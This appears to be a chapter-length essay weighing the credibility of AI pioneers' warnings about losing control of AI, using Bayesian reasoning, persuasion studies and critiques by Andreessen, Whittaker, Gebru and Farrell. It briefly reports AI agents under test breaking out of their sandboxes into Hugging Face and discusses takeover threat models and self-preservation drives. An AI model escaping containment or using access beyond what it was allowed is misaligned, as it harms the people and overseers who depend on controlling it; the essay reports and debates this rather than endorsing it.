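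In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bengio considers this kind of unauthorised action the central threat. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Fortune's headline applied those words to human extinction, but he had actually said he was not worried "at all" about that. The change makes little difference to his meaning, but editors evidently reword sceptics' statements too.

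Even if LeCun is right about the sandboxes, that may not be much comfort. People who fear a loss of control have always expected it to result partly from careless engineering, and one of their standard examples is a machine that does exactly what someone asked in a way nobody wanted. Forlini noted that a safety researcher at OpenAI had also blamed the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity, but saw it as a reason AI might do great harm.

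LeCun also said that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were harming everyone with their warnings, and that some worried employees suffered from "paranoia". TIME's *Yann LeCun* had earlier quoted him comparing existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult". He attributes his opponents' fear to their psychology, and Bengio does the same with his opponents' calm. Either could be right about some people, but neither explanation helps determine whether an agent can be contained.

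He was just as firm in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have. Those are large exceptions, since an agent would need software skills to break into computers or improve other AI systems. He also said that progress would be gradual and that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which works only if people survive the failures and can correct the design.

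LeCun does not easily fit the story of the remorseful inventor. Fortune opened its article about Bengio's "regrets" by saying that all three godfathers of AI were unhappy with its direction and were urging the industry to slow down, but later in the same article reported that LeCun had "resoundingly rejected" any delay.

### Hopfield and Schmidhuber

John Hopfield built his 1982 network to learn how a mind could arise from the wiring of a brain, and did not plan to create a technology. On the day he won the Nobel Prize with Hinton, an interviewer asked whether he shared Hinton's worries, and he said yes. According to the Nobel Prize's *John J. Hopfield* (2024), he explained that people always worry when something looks very powerful and they do not understand why, because they do not know how to control it, "or if control is an issue".

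Hopfield's fear is more modest than Hinton's. As a physicist, he was dissatisfied with being told that the systems work if you go deeply enough into the mathematics, but he did not predict that machines would take over or say when they might surpass people. He expressed no regret in the interview, and the interviewer did not ask whether he had any. He had already shown his unease by signing the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton did not sign it, yet he became the one known for worrying about AI, and Hopfield is usually mentioned as a colleague who agrees with him.

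Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, wants more of the credit for deep learning and sees little to regret. In 1997 he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that can retain information over a long sequence. For several years, much of the speech recognition and translation on phones used it. His group in Switzerland also won the 2011 traffic-sign contest, which makes it seem more likely that others would have made Hinton's advances without him.

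Schmidhuber has argued for years that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun take credit for other people's ideas, including his own. After the 2024 Nobel Prize, he published a report accusing Hopfield and Hinton of plagiarism. He wrote that the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari had described a network like Hopfield's in 1972, and that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained deep networks in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. When Schmidhuber attacked an earlier award, Hinton answered that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. Schmidhuber is often right that someone published an idea earlier, but this does not show that later researchers copied it or that the idea would have spread without them.

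Schmidhuber's dispute over credit also affects the argument about blame, because if he is right about the history, the press has looked to the wrong man for a confession. He does not want to make one himself. In interviews in 2023 he said that nobody could stop AI, that most research aims to make human lives longer and easier, and that he worried more about old hydrogen bombs. He expects machines to become far more intelligent than people. He thinks they will be interested mainly in one another and will move into space, where most of the resources are. Hinton could accept nearly all of that and still be frightened, because people have wiped out many species they had no interest in.

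### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best early example of an AI creator who turned critic, though he did not fear superintelligence. In the mid-1960s he wrote the chatbot ELIZA, which searched each sentence for keywords and used simple rules to turn it into a reply. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist, so someone who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. ELIZA did not understand what people typed, and Weizenbaum never claimed that it did.

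Joseph Weizenbaum was alarmed by how people responded to his chatbot, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them, because they call for compassion and judgement that come from living a human life. He also objected to the military's influence on computer science and suspected that governments would use speech recognition to listen to their citizens. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", dismissed the book as moralistic.

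Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and scientists who disclaimed responsibility troubled him as much as any machine did. He regretted what people were ready to believe about ELIZA more than he regretted ELIZA itself. Even so, when the writer Ben Tarnoff retold his story for The Guardian in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the headline described the inventor of the first chatbot as having "turned against AI".

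Weizenbaum's objections did not depend on machines being powerful, so pointing out that ELIZA was primitive did not answer them. LeCun's argument that language models are too limited to take over would not have reassured him either. Bengio raised a similar concern to Weizenbaum's in September 2026, when he told AFP that AI agents might form personal connections with people and persuade them to act against the common good, as RTL Today reported.

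### Why makers of the same technology disagree

| Maker | What he built | What changed his mind | Regret | What he did next | How the press told it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Methods for modelling language and sequences | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Admits he was short-sighted | Founded LawZero to build safer AI | A second godfather with regrets |
| LeCun | Convolutional networks | Nothing so far | None, and takes pride in the work | Founded AMI Labs to build a different kind of AI | The godfather who disagrees |
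| Hopfield | A network that stores patterns | No single event; uneasy that nobody understands the systems | None expressed | Signed the 2023 call for a pause | Hinton's worried co-winner |
| Schmidhuber | Long short-term memory | Nothing so far | None, and wants more credit | Continued his research and the credit dispute | Another "father of AI", unafraid |
| Weizenbaum | ELIZA | How people treated the program | More about the reaction than the program | Wrote a book on what computers should not do | The inventor who turned against AI |

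AI's builders disagree about its dangers more than we would expect if building it gave them special insight into those dangers. Counting the pioneers on each side does not help much, because it is easy to find more for either side and their views are not always fully independent. Bengio's essay, for example, credits Hinton's argument about digital networks. Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that the present alarm is itself harmful.

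The builders know things that outsiders don't, but each knows different things. LeCun spent more than ten years trying to get machines to predict what happens next in a video, which proved far harder than predicting text. He told Manyika that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language and was surprised at how well the simple method worked there. Bengio was working on the kind of reasoning that language models seemed to lack when the models began to acquire it, and Hinton was comparing digital hardware with the brain. Each man's forecast resembles the problem he was working on. Their expertise covers the strengths and failings of particular systems, but none of them has any experience of machines more intelligent than people.

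*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. Their ratings of nine statements tended to fall into two groups. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and were more likely to think that people can simply turn off a misbehaving system. Others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Hinton's description of AI as a new species fits the second group's view.

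The experts were less polarised than the famous names. While 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought such risks are generally overstated. Some must have held both views, which are compatible. Only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, so many shared LeCun's doubts about those methods.

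Field suggests this is because many sceptics do not know the safety research. About 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The abstract's figure of 21 per cent who had heard of it counts only those who knew it at least fairly well.) Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

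The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers could have produced much of that correlation, since they use such terms in their work and were far more worried than the other respondents. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. It may also be that worry leads people to read about safety, not that reading about safety makes them worry. Field emailed 1,090 people, and the roughly one in ten who replied may have had unusually strong views.

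Field also had the experts read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, before asking for their views again. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences were too small to show that any passage had an effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result fits Bengio's experience. He read a book on the subject in 2019 and carried on as before until a machine did something he had not expected.

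LeCun knows the argument about instrumental convergence, which he debated with Russell and Bengio in a long public exchange in 2019, and he thinks good engineering will deal with the problem. Future incidents could partly test this. If he is right, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face should become rare as companies build better sandboxes, but if Bengio is right, more capable agents will keep escaping sandboxes that competent engineers thought were secure.

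## Why a warning from the maker can be more believable

People who cannot check a warning about AI for themselves may give more weight to one from Hinton, who helped build the technology, than to the same warning from someone who has always campaigned against it. One explanation is that Hinton's warning is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's own interests, and people seldom make such claims unless they believe them.

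American courts use this idea cautiously. They normally exclude hearsay, but they may admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it, though that belief could still be false.

### The listener's calculation

How much listeners learn from a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. They learn very little from someone who would almost certainly have given it in either case, and much more from someone who would probably have kept quiet about a harmless technology.

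Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

odds after the warning = odds before it × *P*(warning if the danger is real) ÷ *P*(warning if it is not)

*P* stands for probability, and statisticians call the result of the division the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a technology is dangerous, a probability of 20 per cent. Its maker is reluctant to speak because of his pride, friends and income. He would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, so his warning multiplies the listener's odds by 8 to give 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

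The result is the same for an imagined 1,000 such technologies, of which 200 are dangerous. The makers warn about 80 of the dangerous ones and raise false alarms about 40 of the other 800, so 80 of their 120 warnings, or two-thirds, are correct.

A campaigner who distrusts new technology might warn with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.80 if it were not. Out of 1,000 technologies, 200 of them dangerous, she would warn about 190 of the dangerous ones and 640 of the safe ones. Her warning should therefore raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20 to about 23 per cent.

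| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant maker | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% | 14% |
| Campaigner | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
| Maker who gains praise by warning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 33% | 16% |

The campaigner may be honest and well informed, and she may have excellent arguments, which the listener should judge separately. The calculation covers only the fact that she gave a warning. Her silence would be stronger evidence of safety than the maker's. If she looked at a new technology and found nothing to complain about, belief in the danger should fall from 20 to 6 per cent. The maker's silence should lower it only to 14 per cent, because he often keeps quiet about real dangers.

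The bottom row shows how easily the maker's advantage can shrink. If warning the public also brings him invitations and admiring profiles, he might do it with probability 0.2 even if there were no danger, and belief would then reach only about 33 per cent. Vanity or a wish for redemption could therefore greatly reduce the value of a warning even if such motives swayed him only occasionally. Keeping the probability that he warns about a real danger at 0.4 is a little harsh, since a maker who enjoys praise would be readier to give that warning too. But even at 0.55, belief would reach only about 41 per cent.

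The result also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. Someone who regards an AI takeover as science fiction might start with odds of 1 to 999. The reluctant maker's warning would multiply those odds by eight, which still leaves the probability below 1 per cent. Two people who agree about Hinton's honesty and knowledge can therefore hear the same interview and reasonably end up with very different beliefs.

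### Whether people listen this way

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a speaker of low standing, in this case a criminal, could persuade people by arguing against his own interest. According to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. A criminal would hardly ever ask for tougher policing unless he thought it was needed, and in this he resembles a maker who reluctantly warns about his own work.

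*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a more elaborate experiment by Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Rapid changes might cause the company financial trouble, while gradual ones might permanently pollute a river. The researchers worded the description to leave participants neutral. Participants then received part of a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side. The researchers varied whether he had previously been connected with industry or with environmentalists, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

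The lawyer was less persuasive when he said what people expected from his past or his audience. If he had worked with environmentalists, people thought he was sincere but saw the issue from one side, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was addressing environmentalists, people thought he was insincere and suspected him of saying what his listeners wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

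Both biases could affect someone who works on AI at Google. He might hold back because frank remarks could hurt the company, and leaving would solve that problem. But if 50 years of work on neural networks have led him to overestimate what they can do, he will still overestimate them after he leaves.

A sincere warning can therefore be weak evidence. A maker might always say what he thinks but be a poor judge of danger. If he has a 60 per cent chance of believing that a dangerous technology is dangerous, and a 40 per cent chance of believing that a safe one is, his warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would raise a listener's belief that the technology is dangerous from 20 to about 27 per cent. If he gave up his salary and his friends to deliver the warning, listeners could be surer that he meant it, but he would be no better at judging danger.

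Psychologists disagree somewhat about how reliable the advantage of an unexpected speaker is. Petty, Fleming and colleagues wrote that research has "consistently found" that people trust a speaker more, and think the message more valid, when he says something they did not expect. Their example is a politician who speaks to environmentalists without taking their side. He is risking votes, so listeners assume that he is telling the truth. Wood was more cautious, noting that some experiments had failed to find the effect and that few had measured what people expected. In a 1968 study that she cites, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. The participants evidently discounted predictable speakers less than one should discount the campaigner in the table.

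Wood also suspected that the advantage might disappear if the speaker's position was very far from the listener's own. Listeners might then attribute his position entirely to something other than the facts. Many people probably react this way when they first hear the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Bayes' rule gives a similar result for someone who starts at odds of 1 to 999, though that person would still become slightly more convinced.

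Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) compared the effect of the same policy messages when they came from different political leaders. The leaders persuaded people when listeners did not expect the message and the source seemed reliable. This also fits the Bayesian account, in which a surprising warning is weak evidence if the speaker cannot tell a dangerous technology from a safe one.

### Converts and self-critics

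Hinton usually explains his warning by describing what he used to think. This kind of warning is a conversion message, in which the speaker explains why he gave up the opposite view. It could persuade people because they trust someone who admits a mistake, or because hearing both views makes the argument seem stronger.

In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They showed 727 American adults one of three clips from a speech by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. In one clip, Lynas argued for the crops. In another of almost the same length, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. A longer clip added an account of how he had changed his mind. He had realised he was accepting the science on climate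 change while rejecting it on crops, which led him to read the research.

Viewers of either conversion clip rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger, on a seven-point scale, than viewers of the plain one did. Ratings of his credibility differed by only 0.02 points for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one, small enough to be due to chance. Explaining the change of mind at length made no difference. The researchers concluded that conversion messages persuade by making the arguments seem stronger, not by making the speaker seem more credible.

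The experiment does not fully establish this. Participants gave their opinions of the crops before they rated the arguments, and one question about each argument was whether it had made them feel confident about the crops. People who had come to like the crops for some other reason might have rated the arguments highly as a result. The conversion was also not the only difference between the clips. Lynas answered objections in two of them but not in the third, and a lifelong supporter of the crops could have answered the same objections.

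The comparison had another problem, because 54 per cent of those who saw the plain clip said afterwards that Lynas had changed his mind, although the clip did not show this. If so many of the comparison group already thought he was a convert, the experiment could easily have missed some of the credibility that a convert gains. A 1975 study of messages against alcohol, cited by Lyons and colleagues, gives some reason to expect such a gain. People in that study thought better of a reformed alcoholic as a speaker than of a lifelong teetotaller.

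The effect on opinions was small. Lyons and colleagues estimated that the stronger-seeming arguments shifted attitudes to the crops by 0.15 on a combined scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ). The clips' remaining effect was slightly in the opposite direction, but could have been due to chance. Together, the two effects come to about 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one.

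It is also unclear whether the result would apply to Hinton. The researchers tested only a shift like Lynas's, from fear to reassurance, while Hinton went from enthusiasm to alarm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* also notes that many participants did not have strong views about the crops. Such views are probably easier to change than a settled belief that machines cannot take over.

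Some scientists go beyond changing their minds and criticise their own work. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) examined how the public reacts to such self-criticism. In the first study, 337 German speakers read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said either that he now doubted one of his old studies or that he saw nothing wrong with it. He also said whether he would adopt reforms such as making his data public.

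When Romberg criticised himself, readers rated his integrity and benevolence between 0.2 and 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale. They did not consider him more expert or expect his future findings to be more credible. His promise to adopt reforms had a much larger effect, raising the credibility of his future research by about 1.3 to 1.4 points.

The researchers then added a version in which the scientist said nothing about whether he doubted his earlier results. Among the 288 people in this part of the second study, the credibility rating was 4.28 for the scientist who expressed doubts, 4.24 for the one who said nothing and 3.63 for the one who said he had no doubts. Self-criticism therefore added almost nothing to his credibility. It had looked beneficial in the first study mainly because he was compared with a scientist who seemed too sure of himself.

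These results come from attentive readers, while a newspaper's audience also includes people who misremember an interview. In the first study alone, the researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished it, including 105 who could not correctly report what Romberg had said about his past work or his plans.

A scientist who stays silent may do worse if someone else has already challenged the work. The University of Houston's *Common* describes research in which another team had failed to reproduce a scientist's result. People trusted the scientist more if he admitted being wrong than if he defended the finding or declined to comment, probably because "no comment" looks evasive. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026) extended the question to politicians in four studies with 736 participants, using stories about invented politicians and about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Whatever their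 own politics, people tended to think better of a politician who admitted a mistake than of one who refused to.

An admission is not much of a sacrifice, however, if audiences think better of people who admit mistakes. Speakers may still find it painful, and many wrongly expect it to ruin their reputations. But a speaker who knows how audiences react could admit a mistake to win their approval, which would make him more like the maker in the bottom row of the table.

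### What carries the evidence in Hinton's case

When Hinton left Google, newspaper readers learned that he was an expert, had changed his mind, had given up a paid job and had some regrets. These facts need not go together. A Google receptionist could have resigned in alarm without knowing much about neural networks, and an expert could have been worried for 30 years without changing his mind or regretting anything. Each fact is therefore worth considering separately as evidence of the danger.

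Expertise matters because an expert should be better at telling a dangerous technology from a harmless one. Hinton made a related point in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview that aired eight days after the news of his departure. He said that the people developing superintelligence would need to run many small experiments on how to control it, and that nobody should leave the question to philosophers. He said that anyone who has written a computer program knows how quickly you find out, by trying things, that you didn't understand them.

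By that standard, Hinton's expertise doesn't extend as far ahead as the takeover he fears, and he more or less admitted this in the same interview. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog, where you can see clearly for 100 yards and not at all at 200, and he put the limit at about five years. Other makers with similar expertise disagree with him.

Hinton's change of mind is a reason to believe his warning, beyond his expertise. He had believed for about 50 years that the brain was the better design, so he was unlikely to give up that belief for no reason. He also explained what had changed his mind, so other people can examine his reasons.

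One of the reasons Hinton gave PBS was about storage. He said that a chatbot such as ChatGPT had about a trillion connection strengths, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew thousands of times more than any person. He concluded that it probably had a better way of getting information into its connections. An obvious objection is that the chatbot had also read vastly more than anyone could in a lifetime, and that people can learn a great deal from very few examples. Even so, a listener who weighs the argument and the objection has learned something about AI that does not depend on trusting Hinton.

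The discoveries that alarmed Hinton all concern how capable the machines are. If AI were going to surpass people soon but remain easy to control, he would still have seen the same chatbots in 2023 and would probably have been just as shocked. Since he was likely to change his mind in either case, his change of mind is weak evidence about whether people will lose control. It was better evidence that powerful AI would arrive sooner than he had thought, but people can now watch the systems improve for themselves.

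Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones may be better evidence of what he sincerely thought about control than his later warnings. He was not campaigning for anything then and had little to gain by saying it. But the remark was a general observation about intelligence, not based on any discovery about neural networks, so his expertise added less to it than his fame suggests.

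A change of mind is also informative only when it is new. By 2026 Hinton had been warning about AI for more than three years, and anyone who invited him to speak knew what he would say. Another warning from him now has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the campaigner's, unless he brings a new argument or new evidence. If he announced that he had been wrong and that the machines were safe, people should pay close attention.

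Hinton gave up little by leaving Google, since he had meant to retire at about that age anyway, though his departure is what people most often take for a sacrifice. He also didn't leave to reveal secrets. When PBS asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really."

Hinton explained more modestly why leaving Google mattered. He told PBS that it would not be quite honest to take a company's money and ignore its interests when talking to the media. After leaving, he said, he could say good things about Google "and be more credible".

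He was right about this, as an example shows. Suppose a listener thinks Google is equally likely to be behaving responsibly or irresponsibly. An employee might praise the company with probability 0.95 if it is responsible and 0.85 if it is not, so his praise should raise the listener's confidence in Google from 50 to only about 53 per cent. A former employee has less reason to be polite. If the probabilities for him are 0.6 and 0.2, his praise should raise the listener's confidence to 75 per cent. The gain could be smaller if he still has friends at the company or financial ties to it.

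If leaving Google made Hinton's praise of the company more credible, then by the same reasoning it should have made his criticism of the industry slightly less credible, because he no longer risked his job by criticizing it. A public warning from a serving Google vice-president would have been more surprising, and listeners would have had more reason to infer that he strongly believed it. But an employee may soften what he says or leave out the worst of it, so listeners probably got a fuller account of Hinton's views after he left.

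Hinton's warnings could still damage his reputation after he retired, as old colleagues feared, but he told them he did not care about his legacy, so risking it was not much of a sacrifice. He also gained a much larger audience than he had as a researcher. It is therefore hard to say whether he is closer to the reluctant maker or to the one who gains praise by warning, and the table shows that the answer matters a good deal.

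Regret has the weakest connection with the danger. Hinton's regret comes from his belief that AI may turn out badly, and he will feel much the same whether that belief is true or false, just as someone who wrongly thinks he left the gas on will worry as much as someone who is right. Once a listener knows what Hinton believes, learning that he also regrets his work should not change the listener's estimate of the danger.

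Regret could still help persuade a listener who doubts that Hinton means what he says, and who might reasonably take distress about his life's work as evidence of sincerity. But by his own account his regrets were slight, so they are only weak evidence. When PBS asked him to look back on his life's work and say whether he was optimistic, he replied that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, and that people should put a lot of effort into making the outcome as good as possible. He expressed no regret in the interview, and his case for taking the danger seriously was no weaker without it.

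## Reasons to discount a remorseful inventor

Hinton's critics use his faults to argue for different conclusions. Some faults would make his warning less likely to be true, while others would suggest that he does not mean it or that journalists should have interviewed someone else. Critics often mix these complaints, so a fair objection to Hinton's fame can look like an objection to his argument.

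### Confessing to take the credit

In June 2023, a month after Hinton left Google, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that when Oppenheimer agonised over the bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann responded, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thought the same motive explained much of the alarm about AI, since confessing lets people proclaim the importance of their work without openly boasting. He did not name Hinton, but he wrote that some of the alarmed were "actual innovators of the technology".

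The quotation is doubtful, because Andreessen gives no source for it and people repeat it in several wordings. Von Neumann could well have said something like it, though. He had helped design the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and choose the target cities, and may have had little patience with colleagues who talked about sin. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam’s Interview (1979)*, that von Neumann "didn't especially like Oppenheimer", although he testified fairly at the 1954 hearing.

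The remark fits Oppenheimer up to a point, whoever said it. According to Physics Today, he often disclaimed the title "father of the A-bomb" but was also frequently proud of his part in making the bomb. When he wrote about the scientists' "troubled sense of responsibility", in an article quoted by TIME, he added that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals". The chemists and engineers who produced the uranium and plutonium might have read that confession as a claim to credit.

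The suspicion that a remorseful inventor is claiming credit fits Hinton less well than Oppenheimer. Someone with that motive would probably exaggerate his role, but Hinton says AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him. He also denies feeling guilty. He may still enjoy the attention, which would weaken his warning as evidence, but he could enjoy it and still believe what he says.

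Andreessen was trying to explain why those "actually building and funding AI" talked about catastrophe, and he advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words". His better evidence was about people other than Hinton, who had stopped building AI by then.

Andreessen also suspected financial motives. Borrowing from the history of Prohibition, he divided campaigners for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. He counted professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because they earn their living from alarm about AI. By that test Andreessen, who opposes such regulation, is a bootlegger too. Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in.

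Ulam was more careful about motives. He suggested that Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb because revolutionaries often dislike the next revolution, but he told his interviewer that this was only speculation and asked, "How can you tell other people's motives, what they really are?"

Andreessen himself conceded that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer. He answered that AI is mathematics and code, and that because it is not alive, it can no more want to kill anyone than a toaster can. This bears on whether the warning is true, but it is a weak reply. A chess program is not alive either, and it will still take your queen if that helps it win. People who fear a takeover worry about machines that pursue goals in this sense, whether or not the machines feel anything.

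He also asked what evidence would prove the fear wrong, which is a fairer challenge. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent machine would take over, but researchers can test some of the steps towards a takeover, such as whether AI agents evade their restrictions more often as they become more capable.

### Silence in 2020

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, criticised Hinton for what he had failed to do at Google. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, but the company says she chose to leave. In *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, a Fast Company interview from the week of Hinton's departure, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he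 "didn't really show up" when Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers.

Gebru was a leader of Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. One danger was that models trained on internet text would repeat its prejudices. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When researchers asked it to complete "the white man worked as", its answer included a police officer and a judge, but for "the Black man worked as" it produced "a pimp for 15 years".

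Gebru said the paper had already passed Google's normal approval process when the company told her to take its employees' names off it. She offered to remove her own name if Google revealed who had criticised the paper and made its reviews more transparent, and said she would consider resigning if it didn't. She then emailed a group of women at Google Brain, the company's main AI research team, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned that she had lost her job.

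Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, said the paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research, and in 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her departure. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest petition within two weeks of her departure. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where, according to TIME, she combines research with community building.

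Hinton told Rolling Stone that he never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. That is a reasonable excuse for staying out of an employment dispute he had not witnessed, but not for staying silent about the paper. He could have said that Google should let its researchers publish unwelcome findings about language models and still taken no side on how Gebru came to leave.

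Hinton drew further criticism in May 2023 when he said on CNN that the concerns of critics such as Gebru "aren't as existentially serious" as the possibility of machines taking over. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that the present harms were existential. Hinton meant a threat to the survival of humanity, while Whittaker meant a threat to the lives and livelihoods of particular people. Police in Detroit, for example, arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false facial-recognition match and held her for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant.

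Hinton later gave Rolling Stone a more careful answer. He still thought a takeover was the more serious threat to humanity, but he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He may be right about which danger is greater, but comparing them was still a poor answer to CNN's question about whether he should have stood by his colleagues.

Others objected to how much attention Hinton was getting. The campaign group Free Press published a coalition letter noting that policymakers and technology executives were now asking him for guidance. Its signatories objected to letting "only wealthy white men" decide. Whittaker similarly complained that people had ignored warnings from women, particularly Black women, until they heard from "the father".

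Gebru also disagrees with Hinton on a more basic question, whether people can choose not to build AI. In The Guardian's *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (2023), she compared the AI boom to a gold rush but said that "it's humans who decide whether all this should be done or not". Hinton was saying at the time that it was naive to expect anyone to stop. If Gebru is right, he was treating a choice by a few companies as inevitable, much as he did when he said that somebody else would have built AI anyway.

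He had also told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed, if "personal ease is your metric", but thought employees have more power when they stay and collectively threaten to stop work. Leaving is easier for a rich man of 75 than for a young researcher who needs the salary.

Whittaker's most important point was that people will raise concerns only if it is safe to do so. In her view, senior colleagues who keep quiet while a company removes its critics are tacitly endorsing the punishment. This affects both who deserves praise and what outsiders can learn. If employees expect to lose their jobs for criticising a product, their silence is poor evidence that the product is safe. Hinton's silence in 2020 may have made that problem slightly worse.

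None of this makes a takeover less likely. It also doesn't show that Hinton is insincere about the risk, because in 2020 he did not yet think the danger was close, and Gebru was warning about something else. But it is a good reason not to treat him as an example of courage, and an even better reason to listen to Gebru, who was worried about large language models two years before ChatGPT appeared.

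### The prodigal's welcome

Maria Farrell, a writer who has worked for years with digital rights groups, described the general pattern three years before Hinton left Google. In "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020), she compared repentant technology executives to the prodigal son, who wastes his inheritance and comes home to a feast, while the brother who stayed to work on the farm never got one. Farrell wrote that executives who leave companies such as Google and Facebook receive book deals, think-tank money and invitations to give talks, while activists who had criticised the same companies all along are "all but unemployable".

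One of Farrell's examples was Ross Lajeunesse, who joined Google in 2008, became a senior lobbyist and left in 2019. He then wrote that the company had changed. Farrell replied that Google had been avoiding tax and invading people's privacy for years before he arrived. In her view, the only change was that Google had begun to treat some insiders as it had always treated outsiders.

Farrell's main worry was moral hazard, where people can behave badly because they expect someone else to bear the consequences. She asked why anyone would do the right thing from the beginning if late converts get more credit than early critics. She also complained that the converts go straight from a good job to moral authority, skipping the middle of the parable of the prodigal son, where he wakes up starving in a pigsty and resolves to beg for work as a servant.

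Farrell returned to the subject that September on the blog Crooked Timber, where she signs with her first name. Her post, *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (Maria, 2020), discussed *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary that gives the central role to former technology insiders. She said the missing parts were remorse and giving up status "to those who did the right thing all along".

Hinton's story also has no equivalent of the pigsty, where the prodigal son hit bottom before repenting, and he has not claimed that it does. Journalists implied one when they wrote that he regretted his life's work.

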